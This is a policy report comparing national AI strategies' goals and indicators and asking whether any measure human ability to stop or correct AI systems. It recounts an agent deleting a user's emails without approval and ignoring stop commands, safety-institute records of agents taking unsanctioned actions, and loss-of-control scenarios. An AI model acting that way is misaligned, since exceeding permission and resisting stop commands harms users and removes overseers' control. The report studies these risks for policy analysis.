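# How national AI strategies define success and whether any measure controllability

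## What is a national AI strategy, and what would it mean for one to measure controllability?

A national AI strategy is a document in which a government states what it wants from artificial intelligence (AI) and how it plans to get it. Most strategies cover research funding, skills, data and the growth of domestic industry. About 95 countries had published one by the end of 2025. Many governments also choose numerical measures for judging the plan, such as the share of businesses that use AI, and these show what the government counts as success. Controllability, the degree to which people can direct, correct and stop an AI system, could be one of these measures. Whether any government measures it depends partly on what counts as a strategy, as controllability and as a measure.

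Governments have published national AI strategies under names such as "action plan", "strategic program" and "policy framework", so counting them requires a definition. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026) requires a document to be strictly about AI and to cover the whole country. This excludes digital strategies that have a chapter on AI. It also excludes plans for a single sector or department, including two Canadian documents with "AI strategy" in their titles, one for the federal public service and one for the defence department and armed forces.

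Canada nevertheless has the best claim to have started the genre, with its Pan-Canadian AI Strategy of 2017. China and Finland followed in the same year. For the next two years, most strategies came from technologically advanced states and covered research and development, talent and broad ethical commitments. The pace then picked up, and Faveri and Bhasin count 49 countries with a strategy by the end of 2020, 68 by the end of 2022 and 95 by the end of 2025. By then another 30 were working on one, and the governments of five more had called for one. Most major economies have now revised their first plan or are revising it, and the newer versions give more weight to computing power, national data and safety frameworks.

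These totals are approximate. The appendix to the same study lists 93 countries with a published strategy and 32 with one in progress, but ten of the 93 documents are not publicly accessible. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's HAI institute, describes Mexico and South Africa as still developing their strategies, while Faveri and Bhasin count both as complete. The totals also change as countries make progress. Gabon was among the five countries that had only called for a strategy, but *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that by 30 November 2026 officials and development partners had reviewed a draft and the government was moving to finalise it.

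Gabon is typical of the countries that have recently adopted a strategy. According to Stanford HAI, emerging economies adopted more than half of the new national strategies in 2024. Developers in the United States and China build most frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The typical new strategy therefore comes from a state that uses these models but has no authority over the firms that make them.

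### Strategies, laws, institutes and pledges

A national AI strategy states what a government intends to do. Stanford HAI warns that its own map of strategies shows "policy intent rather than actual progress", and nobody can take a government to court for missing a goal in an action plan. A law, by contrast, creates duties that a regulator or a court can enforce. America's AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025, is a strategy. SB 53, which the governor of California signed that September, is a law that makes developers of large models disclose their safety protocols and report incidents. The European Union's AI Act is also a law, but the Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 to help companies comply with it is voluntary.

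*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law.

AI safety institutes are a separate case. These government bodies test advanced AI models and study their risks, and some of their work comes close to measuring control. Schwab and colleagues report that in July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published an account of agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute had recorded nineteen such events across ten evaluation runs. It counted these failures of control as part of a testing programme, and the count would become part of a national strategy only if the government adopted it there as a measure of its own progress.

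Company pledges are the least like a national strategy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts from over 30 countries and international organisations, uses the term "Frontier AI Safety Framework" for a developer's protocols. Under a typical framework, if a model reaches a capability threshold, which the company sets and can change, the company will take a stated precaution.

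A government may work on AI control without mentioning it in its national strategy. The omission is good evidence of what the government chose to count as success, but it doesn't show much about the government's other work.

### Loss of control, alignment and controllability

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs work on AI alignment at Meta, was trying out OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. Yue had connected hers to her inbox and told it to ask for approval before acting. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), it began deleting her emails anyway and continued despite repeated commands to stop. She stopped it by going to the Mac mini it ran on and terminating it there. The agent deleted hundreds of emails, according to an AI-generated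 summary in the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026).

According to Yue, the agent had lost her instruction during "context compaction", a step in which the software condenses the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. The ordinary way of correcting the agent, a typed command, did not work. Both failures can be explained without assuming that the agent had hostile aims.

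This was a failure of controllability, but Yue regained control by crossing a room, so it fell well short of what most specialists mean by loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses that term for scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Such scenarios would require AI systems that can undermine human control, have a propensity to do so, and are deployed where they have the access to do harm. Experts disagree sharply about how likely this is, with some considering the scenarios implausible and others thinking outcomes as bad as human extinction are possible. The report sets aside what it calls passive loss of control, where people rely on AI for so many decisions that their own influence declines without any system resisting them.

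The EU's Code of Practice, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This wording doesn't require the loss to be permanent, so it covers cases that the expert assessment leaves out. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) compared a range of definitions and found them too diverse to yield a common one. This report draws on both the expert assessment and the Code of Practice, and defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems act outside anyone's control and people cannot reliably correct, interrupt or shut them down.

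*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a deeper complaint about all of these, that most writing on the subject discusses the loss of control without first explaining what control is. The paper defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, for instance if AI disrupts the supply of something they depend on. This view is coherent but too broad for reading government documents, since almost any economic goal in a strategy would count as a passage about control. The paper also makes a narrower, more useful point, that control comes in degrees and at different levels, and losing it at a lower level need not mean losing it higher up. Yue, for example, could no longer control the agent by message but still controlled the computer.

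Alignment is the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that shows how the match can fail. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, and during training the coin was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin.

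Alignment concerns what a system pursues, while controllability concerns what people can do if it pursues the wrong thing. The coin-seeking agent was misaligned but fully controllable, since the researchers could switch it off at any time. A system might also be well aligned but very hard to stop, and its owners might not discover this until it became misaligned. The two properties are linked because a misaligned system has more reason to conceal its actions or resist shutdown. A government that funds alignment research is working on a related problem, but it has not measured whether anyone can stop the systems its citizens use.

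Controllability already has its own technical literature. In April 2024, the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems*, a specification that places systems on a spectrum from no external control to direct control. It has a section on levels of controllability and covers the handover of control from machine to operator, which should ideally happen within reasonable limits of time and complexity. Under the specification, the effectiveness of control can be tested. The specification is more permissive than the definition used here in one respect, because its "controller" may be a human or another external agent, including a second AI system.

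The difference now matters in practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) notes that frontier developers increasingly use AI to oversee AI, so human operators may struggle to verify the oversight itself. It also lists interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agents. The document is a research agenda from a meeting that Singapore's government organised, and no state has bound itself to it as a strategy.

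### Mention, commitment, indicator, target

Government statements about loss of control can vary widely in firmness, and four levels are enough to distinguish them. Invented examples illustrate the levels more clearly than real sentences, which tend to mix them.

| Level | Invented sentence | Why it earns the level |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "Advanced AI systems may come to act in ways that their operators cannot reverse." | It names the risk and gives nobody anything to do. |
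| Commitment | "The digital ministry will spend 20 million over three years on a unit that tests whether operators can shut down advanced AI agents." | It states an action, with a responsible body and a budget. A date would also do. |
| Indicator | "Each year the ministry will publish the share of tested agents that halt within ten seconds of a stop command." | It names a quantity that the government will track, without a value to reach. |
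| Target | "By 2030, at least 99 percent of tested agents will halt within ten seconds of a stop command." | It gives the indicator a value and a date. |

Measurable targets are common in national AI strategies, but for subjects other than controllability. Canada's strategy of June 2026, "AI for All", aims to raise AI adoption from just over 12 percent to 60 percent by 2034, according to Xinhua's *Canada unveils national AI strategy* (2026). The target has a quantity, a starting point, an end point and a deadline, so in 2034 anyone with the adoption figures can check whether Canada met it. The invented sentence about stop commands has the same form, and a government could put a target like it in a strategy.

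Phrases such as "safe and trustworthy AI" do not qualify for any level on the scale because they do not name the risk. Faveri and Bhasin found a commitment to ethical AI use in 68 of the 74 strategies they read, so a scale that credited such general language would include nearly every country without distinguishing between them. A promise to open a safety institute by 2027 counts as a commitment, despite the date, because it contains no quantity.

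A promise to train 500 safety researchers by 2030 is harder to classify. It looks like a target, but it measures the government's effort, and the number of researchers can rise while AI systems become harder to stop. It therefore counts as a commitment on loss of control. To reach the two higher levels, a government has to track something about the systems themselves or about people's power over them.

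The levels grade firmness, not quality. A well-funded commitment might do more good than a precise target for a badly chosen quantity.

### Control over systems and control over supply

Government texts also use "control" and "controllable" to mean freedom from foreign interference, which has little to do with how an AI system behaves. A Chinese official phrase usually translated "secure and controllable" often refers to chips, software and supply chains that no foreign government or company can cut off or tamper with. Europeans tend to discuss the same concern as sovereignty. Stanford HAI defines AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to "act deliberately and make independent decisions" about the development, deployment and governance of AI. The word is also used outside Europe. The OECD's entry on Canada's new strategy describes it as guided by trust, opportunity and sovereignty.

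The American think tank CNAS (2026), which keeps an index of state-backed AI models, reports that more countries are training models from scratch because they fear foreign providers may cut them off. These models now make up about 40 percent of the projects in the index.

Analysts already measure this kind of national control. They increasingly treat the number of state-backed supercomputers as an indicator of "compute sovereignty", and by Stanford HAI's count, Europe and Central Asia went from 3 such clusters in 2018 to 44 in 2025. A reader who searched the strategies for "control" with a figure attached would find many measures like this and could easily mistake them for measures of controllability.

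Control over the supply of AI is separate from control over a system's behaviour, and only human control over behaviour counts towards the four levels. A state could own the chips, the data centre and the model and still run an agent that ignores a command to stop. A country that rents a foreign model may find that it obeys every instruction until the provider withdraws it. "Controllable" can describe either kind of control, and Chinese texts in particular use it for both, so readers can tell which is meant by checking whether the government proposes to control a supplier or a machine's behaviour.

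## What goals do the strategies set?

Governments mostly want the same things from AI: more research, more skilled workers and a more competitive economy. Nearly all promise to use the technology ethically. The broadest evidence comes from Faveri and Bhasin, who closely read 74 national strategies and three regional ones from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic countries.

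The two researchers divided the strategies' contents into goals, approaches and principles. A goal is a result the government wants, an approach is a means of achieving it, and a principle is a standard the government promises to uphold in the process. The researchers built their codebook from recurring patterns they found by reading every document, rather than from a fixed list. They then read every document again, copied out the passages that supported each code, and recorded a 1 if the code was present and a 0 if it was absent.

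| Code | Kind | Documents, out of 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Support national AI research | Approach | 71 |
| Ethical AI use | Principle | 68 |
| Build capacity | Goal | 61 |
| Become an AI leader | Goal | 59 |
| Build capacity through research and development | Goal (specific) | 56 |
| Build capacity through skills | Goal (specific) | 49 |
| Human rights | Goal (specific) | 23 |
| National security | Goal | 15 |

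The two most common codes are support for research, which is a means to a goal, and ethical use, which limits how a government pursues its goals. The most common goal is building capacity. This category is broad enough to include both Jamaica's 2024 strategy, in which the government wanted to give citizens digital literacy, and Canada's 2022 update, which emphasised productivity through excellent research.

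Azin and Zandhessami's *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) found similar priorities in a smaller sample. Economic competitiveness appeared in 95 percent of the strategies and scientific leadership in 90 percent.

Faveri and Bhasin suggest that the strategies may resemble each other partly because later governments borrowed vocabulary from the early movers, Canada, China and Finland. Borrowing is easiest to see in Africa, where the African Union's strategy includes all but two of the goals its members set. The researchers think many members had little capacity to develop an AI policy alone and may have used the Union's strategy as a template.

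Industry may also have influenced these goals. Radu (2021), in *Steering the governance of artificial intelligence*, examined twelve early strategies and found that company representatives often drove the drafting. The committee behind South Korea's strategy had 25 members from the private sector and five from government. Such a committee could be expected to favour growth, though Radu's evidence does not show which passages the company representatives wrote.

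### The same words with different substance

Faveri and Bhasin call the overall pattern "divergence within convergence", a term from research on natural resource policy. It describes governments that adopt the same high-level language but choose different measures to act on it.

Ethics is the clearest example of a goal that is often stated with little detail. Nearly all the governments promised ethical use, but respect for human dignity and diversity and inclusion each appear in fewer than 35 documents. Public consultation and a focus on legislation and regulation each appear in fewer than 30. Azin and Zandhessami reached a similar result by scoring how prominent each objective was, how specific its plans were and what resources it had. Ethical or responsible AI appeared in 85 percent of the strategies they studied, but often with little detail. Economic and scientific objectives had the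 fullest plans.

Both pairs of researchers raise the possibility of "ethics washing", the use of ethical language without real action. Their findings are consistent with this but don't prove it. Some governments have put their rules in laws rather than in their strategies.

Presence-or-absence coding also hides differences in effort, because one sentence about research centres scores the same as a funded national programme. The figure of 71 out of 74 therefore measures how widespread support for research is, but not how much any government will spend on it.

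The sample is also older and less global than its size suggests. It counts updates as separate documents, so a government that has revised its strategy twice can appear three times. Fifty-one of the 74 documents date from 2022 or earlier, including 18 from 2019, so governments wrote most of them before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Faveri and Bhasin report excluding 11 strategies that were not in English, but their appendix marks 20 as non-English, including those of Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Uruguay. Either way, the sample contains little from Spanish-speaking Latin America.

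Newer goals are therefore easy to miss. Canada's priority in 2017 was academic excellence, according to Radu. The OECD lists six pillars in Canada's June 2026 strategy, including protecting Canadians, safeguarding democracy and building sovereign AI infrastructure.

### Three models or four clusters

In *How countries write their AI futures* (LSE Business Review, May 2026), Antoine and Chalmers compare the latest AI strategies of 56 countries with the three models commentators often use to sort countries: American innovation, European regulation and Chinese state direction. They object that the labels describe different kinds of thing, because innovation is something a government wants from AI, while regulation is a way of governing it.

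They scored each text on eight themes: ethics, regulation, growth, innovation, public services, data, workforce and climate. They then built two measures from the scores. "Governance orientation" is the balance between language about ethics and regulation and language about growth and innovation. "Functional emphasis" is the weight a text gives to practical delivery, which includes growth, innovation, public services and data infrastructure. They also grouped the countries into four clusters based on their profiles across all eight themes.

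| Cluster | Some of its members |
|---|---|
| Balanced (Ethics + Regulation), the largest | Canada, France, Germany, Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, South Korea |
| Growth-oriented (Climate + Data) | Austria, Bangladesh, Brazil, Britain, Ethiopia, Italy, Sweden, United States |
| Balanced (Economic + Public) | Argentina, China, Estonia, Greece, India, Japan, Singapore |
| Low-salience (Ethics + Regulation) | Cyprus, Finland, Jamaica, Malawi, United Arab Emirates |

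None of the three models matches any one of the four clusters. EU members appear in all four. The United States shares a cluster with Bangladesh and Ethiopia, and China shares one with India and Japan, neither of which is generally considered a follower of a Chinese model.

The exact clusters depend on how the analysts built them. For instance, growth and innovation count towards both composite measures, so the measures are not independent. Researchers at George Mason University, who used software to find topics in official AI documents, do report an EU cluster. Antoine and Chalmers also cover only strategies, and Europe's regulatory model exists mainly in its laws. They still show that a country's alliances are a poor guide to what its government will write in a strategy.

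An earlier study, *A cluster analysis of national AI strategies* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2023), reached a similar conclusion. Published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, it rated 34 countries as high, medium or low on six aspects of their plans: data management, the handling of algorithms, AI governance, capacity development, target industries and public services. The United States was high on all six and Canada low on all six. Only three pairs of countries had identical profiles: Belgium and Britain, France and Serbia, and Sweden and the United Arab Emirates. Belgium and Britain also share a cluster in the later analysis, but Sweden and the Emirates do not.

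These typologies go out of date quickly because each describes a set of documents at one moment, and a change of government can be enough to move a country to a different category. In 2023, Denford and colleagues described the United States as notable for its concern with the dangers of AI. Antoine and Chalmers, using the 2025 Action Plan, put it in the growth-oriented cluster. They add that the government's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would have changed its placement again. Both studies also predate Canada's new strategy, so their placements of Canada are out of date.

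### Why the figures for national security differ

Faveri and Bhasin found a national security goal in 15 of 74 documents, or 20 percent. Azin and Zandhessami found one in 45 percent of theirs.

Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of countries. Azin and Zandhessami describe their sample as "15-20" strategies but list 20, so 45 percent would be nine countries. Most on their list are rich or large, including the United States, China, India, France and South Korea, and they found security objectives most prominent in the United States, China and "aligned nations". Faveri and Bhasin also read the strategies of many smaller and poorer countries, such as Jamaica and Zambia. The two results may be consistent. If the same nine countries account for nine of the 15 documents with a security goal, only six of the remaining 54 or so have one, or about one in nine.

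The researchers also read different material. Azin and Zandhessami collected implementation plans and budget documents along with each strategy, so they had more places to find a security objective. Faveri and Bhasin read only the strategies and note that governments may address military AI in other documents, as Canada did in its 2026 Defence Industrial Strategy. Denford and colleagues were surprised to find no country planning to support its defence industry with AI, because the US Department of Defense accounted for about 85 percent of federal AI spending in 2022.

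The higher figure comes from the older sample, so it doesn't show that security has become more important over time. The strategies that Azin and Zandhessami list in that sample date from 2017 to 2021.

The count also depends on how security is defined. Radu looked specifically for military interests and found them in three of twelve strategies: China's, France's and the United States'. A broader definition would include some of what governments now call sovereignty. The British think tank Chatham House reports that middle powers increasingly see their dependence on American cloud and AI providers as a national security risk, and that this pushes them towards domestic computing capacity and open-source models. A coder could reasonably classify such a plan as infrastructure rather than security.

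### No category for control

The codebook in Faveri and Bhasin's appendix has a code for national security but none for human control of AI systems, loss of control or the ability to shut a system down. The nearest entries are an approach called "Ensure Safety and Security" and two principles, "Safe and Responsible AI" and "Addresses Safety and Ethical Risks".

These categories are too broad to show whether a strategy addresses control. If one government had promised to test whether operators can stop AI agents and another had promised only "safe AI", the coders would probably have given both a 1 under the safety codes, although only the first promise is a commitment on loss of control.

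The lack of a code is still weak evidence that goals about control are uncommon. Because Faveri and Bhasin derived their codes from the texts, they would probably have created one for a goal about control that appeared in dozens of strategies. But they could easily have missed a handful of such passages, especially in recent strategies, of which the sample has few. They list AI safety frameworks among the elements future researchers could add to the codebook. Their study is good evidence of what governments commonly want from AI, but it can't establish how many address loss of control.

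The other comparisons have the same gap. Antoine and Chalmers have no theme for safety, and none of Azin and Zandhessami's twelve objectives concerns it directly. Denford and colleagues group security and risks with intellectual property, social inequality and interoperability under AI governance. Radu mentions uncertainty about "loss of technological control" in her opening sentence, but she analyses the division of roles between governments and companies.

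Most of these researchers were studying economic policy, ethics or public administration, and their categories suit those subjects. Anyone who wants to know what governments have written about control has to search the documents for it specifically.

### Goals of rank and goals that all can reach

The 59 documents with the goal of becoming an AI leader raise a different problem, because not every country can lead. Leadership is a goal of rank, meaning that success depends on a country's position relative to others, so Britain and France cannot both become the world leader in AI. Other goals are absolute, meaning that success depends only on a country's own results. According to *Strategising AI at the National Level*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, the British government's 2021 strategy aimed for AI to benefit all sectors and regions, which Britain could achieve whether or not France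 did too.

The same government often sets both absolute goals and goals relative to other countries. Radu found that Britain, China and the United States all aimed to lead AI development worldwide. At most one can succeed, even if all three build excellent research systems and raise their citizens' incomes. Numerical targets can also be absolute, such as the share of firms that use AI, or relative, such as a place in an international index.

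The figure of 59 probably overstates how many governments seek world leadership. Faveri and Bhasin's leadership code includes regional leadership, as well as specific codes such as innovation, sustainability, international cooperation and human rights, so the 23 documents with a human rights goal count under leadership. In Radu's sample, only three of the twelve governments aimed for world leadership. Germany wanted technological sovereignty, South Korea wanted to correct market failures for its most vulnerable people, and the United Arab Emirates wanted to be the first buyer of advanced technology.

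More countries can succeed when each aims to lead a region rather than the world. Kenya's government wants the country to be Africa's leading AI hub, and it could achieve this without stopping another country from leading in Europe or Latin America. But only one country can lead in Africa, so Kenya's success would mean failure for any neighbour with the same aim.

Few countries could lead the world in AI. The World Economic Forum (2026) reports that the United States and China receive about 65 percent of global investment in the AI value chain, which runs from chips and data centres to applications. They invest in every part of it, and few other economies could afford to. Israel also aspires to be an "AI superpower", according to Chatham House, but it has concentrated on areas such as military robotics and cybersecurity.

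Most countries have a better chance of keeping or extending a particular position in the AI supply chain than of overtaking the United States. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the chain into 14 layers and 137 elements and compare countries' actual positions with what their governments wrote in 117 policy documents. They found that governments tend to name familiar end products, such as large language models, and to overlook the materials, packaging and networking hardware behind them. Vietnam's own firms are linked to only one position in the chain, but four are located in Vietnam, including semiconductor assembly and testing. Companies headquartered in Switzerland are linked to nine positions, but only one is located there. Liu and Turobov caution that neither a company's headquarters nor an activity's location proves that the government controls the activity.

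Some of the talk of leadership may be meant mainly to persuade. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, analysed 22 European strategies, interviewed three people and observed three drafting committees over six months. They found that the drafters deliberately set fear against hope to create urgency, using both warnings about falling behind and promises of leadership. The researchers did not measure how readers reacted, so whether the rhetoric works is unclear. Even so, a government that has publicly promised to lead may find it harder to share its advances with competitors.

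Controllability could be an absolute goal, meaning that one country's success wouldn't prevent another's. Hospitals in Kenya and Israel, for example, could both meet the same standard for reliably stopping the AI agents they use, even in the same year. A government could add a relative goal by promising to lead the world in AI safety, which only one country could do, but every country could still meet the standard for stopping agents.

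## How do governments measure success?

Most of the numbers in national AI strategies measure how widely people and firms use AI, how much research a country produces or how large its AI industry is. Policy evaluators sort such measures into inputs, outputs and outcomes. Inputs are the resources that go into a programme, such as money, staff or computing power. Outputs are what the programme delivers, such as trained graduates or firms that use AI. Outcomes are the wider changes the government wants, such as higher productivity or shorter hospital waits.

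Suppose a ministry spends 500 million to help small firms adopt AI. The money is the input, the 10,000 firms that install AI software are the output, and any extra production per worker is the outcome. Each step is harder to measure than the one before. The ministry knows what it spent, but to count the firms it needs a survey and a definition of "using AI". If productivity then rises, the ministry still has to work out how much of the rise would have happened anyway. Adoption is better classed as an output because a firm can install AI software and gain nothing from it, though some evaluators would call it an early outcome.

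The same distinctions apply to safety spending. A safety institute's budget is an input, the number of models it tests is an output, and an improvement in people's ability to stop AI systems would be an outcome.

### From 56 indicators to 30

*Identifying relevant indicators for monitoring a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Pelissari, Suyama and colleagues, 2025) compares the measures in a dozen strategies. The four researchers had been advising on the revision of Brazil's AI strategy and wanted indicators that Brazil could adopt.

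They began with 56 indicators from the CGEE, a research organisation affiliated with Brazil's science ministry. Thirty of these measured the production of knowledge, mostly through patents, publications and researchers. Another 12 measured AI adoption by schools, public agencies, companies and hospitals. The other 14 covered training, jobs, and the monitoring of laws, international documents and technology trends.

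The researchers then chose 13 countries for their leadership in AI, regional spread or similarity to Brazil. South Africa had no national AI strategy, which left 12: Argentina, Australia, Britain, Canada, Chile, China, France, Germany, India, Mexico, South Korea and the United States. The researchers searched each country's documents for the 56 indicators and counted how many countries used each one. They rated each indicator irrelevant, prevalent or highly prevalent by comparing its count with the average, allowing for how widely the counts varied.

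Most of the 56 indicators appeared in few strategies or none. Nine counted as highly prevalent, but even these were far from universal. One of the most common, the AI skills that employers ask for in job advertisements, appeared in only five of the 12 countries' strategies.

Finally, the researchers looked more closely at the five countries that used indicators most. They added 21 measures missing from the Brazilian list, many of them about money and infrastructure, for a total of 30. An asterisk marks the nine that were already common.

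| Subject | Indicators on the final list |
|---|---|
| Adoption and business | Firms using AI*; AI startups; investment in small firms and startups; firms with AI research departments; revenue from AI products and services |
| Research | Scientific collaboration networks*; AI patents*; AI researchers*; AI papers*; young research groups |
| Training | Postgraduates in AI-related fields*; postgraduate programmes*; technical programming courses*; privately funded scholarships; training centres |
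| Skills and jobs | AI skills required in job vacancies*; experts recruited or repatriated |
| International standing | AI technology competitiveness |
| Politics and society | Share of women or minority groups working in AI; social projects; public sentiment about AI; "ethical pillars in AI" |
| Infrastructure | Large high-performance computing centres; technology transfer hubs; centres of excellence; secure platforms for sharing data; open data cases |
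| Investment | Public research spending; private research spending; support programmes for small firms and startups |

Nothing on the list measures whether AI systems are safe or whether people can control them. The secure platforms protect data from other people. Opinion polls can measure public sentiment, which the researchers took from Canada, but people may feel comfortable with systems that are becoming harder to stop. "Ethical pillars" has no obvious unit, and counting the principles a government has adopted would not show whether anyone followed them.

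The Brazilian strategy touches on control. Under its theme of legislation, regulation and ethical use, the government promised to create parameters for human intervention where an automated decision carries a high risk of harm. Pelissari and colleagues matched five of their 30 indicators to that theme: ethical pillars, firms using AI, AI startups, investment in startups and small firms, and firms with AI research departments. None of the five would show whether the government had created the parameters or whether a person could actually intervene.

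They checked the indicators against the strategy's nine themes, because checking every indicator against every action would have taken between 1,350 and 4,050 comparisons by hand. An indicator counted as relevant to a theme if it served the theme's general purpose or any one of its actions. This method made the gap hard to see, because the 30 indicators covered all nine themes even though the promise on human intervention had no indicator of its own.

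Pelissari and colleagues recommend drawing the first list of indicators from existing databases, such as census data and government agency reports, and choosing indicators that are easy to collect and update. This is sensible advice for a ministry with a small statistics budget, but it makes the list unlikely to include subjects on which nobody yet collects data, as is the case for controllability in most countries.

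### Which governments use indicators

Pelissari and colleagues group the 12 countries by their use of indicators. Argentina, Canada, Germany, Mexico and South Korea use them systematically. Britain, France and India do not, but plan to. Australia, Chile, China and the United States neither use indicators nor plan to.

This division appears to conflict with a finding cited elsewhere in the paper, that Finland, France and Hungary were the only EU members with performance indicators for their AI policies. The paper places France in the middle group because its 2018 strategy contains no indicators, and places Germany, which is not one of those three countries, in the top group. The two counts probably rest on different documents. The researchers' totals also overstate how often governments had named an indicator, because for France, India and the United States they included initiatives or goals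 for which they could imagine one.

A country can be in the top group without measuring anything. Argentina's 2019 plan had 43 objectives, 79 actions and more than 70 indicators, but didn't identify where the data would come from. Mexico's place in the group is doubtful because Stanford HAI still describes the country as developing its strategy.

Even these five governments mostly track inputs and outputs. Germany added federal funding, grants for small firms, startups and publicly funded transfer hubs to the list. Argentina's additions included the computing power available in the country and the number of AI laboratories. South Korea had one clear outcome, the economic effect of AI, and relied on an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey to measure it. Mexico's indicators for government services may also include outcomes, because the drafters tied many of them to improving people's well-being.

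The documents are also old. Most date from between 2016 and 2021, and the British entry describes the 2021 strategy, which left the choice of indicators for later. The study is a good guide to what governments thought worth measuring in the first wave of strategies, but recent documents are better evidence of current practice.

### The numbers in China's 2017 plan

Pelissari and colleagues wrongly state that China's 2017 plan "does not mention any quantitative metrics or indicators". DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), an English version of the plan by specialists in Chinese technology policy, contains targets for the size of the AI industry at three dates.

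| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

The industry would have to grow by about 20 percent a year throughout the decade to meet each of the core targets in turn. These figures were not hard to find, since the 2030 pair appears in the plan's summary, *National New Generation AI Plan*, on the OECD policy portal where the researchers started their search. In December 2017 China's industry ministry followed the plan with a programme for 2018 to 2020, which also had "some concrete metrics", according to the introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* of it.

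The most likely explanation is that the researchers were looking for the 56 Brazilian indicators, which included no measure of investment or revenue. They noticed the omission and added financial measures afterwards. China, which set its goals in yuan, would therefore have scored poorly in the first search, but it should not be counted among the countries without numerical targets.

In the plan, the State Council, China's cabinet, set two figures for the size of the industry in 2025. It also wanted China to have formed "AI security assessment and control capabilities" by that year, but it attached no figure to this goal and did not specify what would count as meeting it. Anyone with industry statistics can check whether the core industry passed 400 billion yuan, but the plan provides no way to check whether China formed the control capabilities.

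### Current targets

China's main current targets for AI use come from its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025, which Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated as *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025). The Government of Canada's targets appear in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), also called "AI for All". The European Union set its target in a 2022 decision on digital policy. That decision is a law and covers much more than AI, so it is not a national AI strategy, but its targets guide 27 national governments.

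| Source | Target | Starting point | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2017 plan | Core AI industry worth over 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | Over 150 billion yuan, the target for 2020 | Outcome |
| China, "AI Plus" | Penetration of new smart devices and AI agents above 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030 | None given | Output |
| European Union | At least 75 percent of firms using cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030 | AI alone: 7.7 percent in 2021 | Output |
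| Canada | 60 percent of businesses using AI by 2034 | 12 percent | Output |
| Canada | Up to 90,000 AI-related jobs and work placements, mainly for young people, by 2031 | None given | Output |
| Canada | Up to 250,000 new jobs through AI adoption by 2031 | None given | Outcome |
| Canada | GDP 3 percent higher, a gain of nearly $200 billion | None given | Outcome |

None of these targets concerns control. The table omits inputs because governments usually state them as budgets, without a level to reach by a given date. Canada's government has promised $700 million for affordable computing power and will increase the number of research chairs it funds from 130 to nearly 200. Its partners have proposed to provide 850 megawatts of computing capacity by 2030, but the government was still finalising those partnerships when it published the strategy.

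### What counts as using AI

China, the EU and Canada all have AI adoption targets, but the targets measure different things, so China's 90 percent and Canada's 60 percent are not comparable.

China's 90 percent figure combines smart devices with AI agents. The State Council's examples of new smart devices include phones, computers, cars, robots, home appliances and wearables with AI. It did not specify whether the 90 percent is a share of people, households, firms, devices sold or something else. China might pass 90 percent largely because people replace their phones. But if agents make up much of the rise, the government will be measuring success by the spread of the systems whose controllability is most in question.

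The European target is looser still as a measure of AI. A firm counts towards the 75 percent if it uses cloud computing, data analytics or AI, so a firm that rents cloud storage and uses no AI counts. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026) reports that 20.0 percent of firms used AI in 2025, up from 7.7 percent in 2021. CADE (2026), a digital policy project, cites the same report as showing that 46.7 percent used cloud computing and 39.9 percent used data analytics. Many firms use more than one of the three, so from these figures alone, the share using at least one could be anywhere from 46.7 to 100 percent. The EU could reach its target without any more firms adopting AI if enough firms adopted cloud computing.

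Canada's target covers only AI, but its definition may shift. The 12 percent is Statistics Canada's figure for the share of businesses that used AI to produce goods or services in the year to mid-2025. Later in the strategy, the government describes the goal as 60 percent of businesses having "adopted AI tools". That could be much easier to achieve, because nearly half of the owners of small and medium-sized firms have already experimented with generative AI tools, and such firms make up almost all Canadian businesses. The comparison in 2034 will be fair only if the statisticians ask the same question as in 2025.

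The Commission has had to deal with this problem in measuring 5G coverage. Its figure for mobile coverage reached 96.8 percent in 2025, but that figure includes any place where a phone can find a 5G signal, however slow the connection. Officials now label the measure "basic 5G". An indicator for controllability could have the same flaw if, for example, a government counted every AI agent with a stop button without checking whether the buttons worked.

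### Growth and jobs

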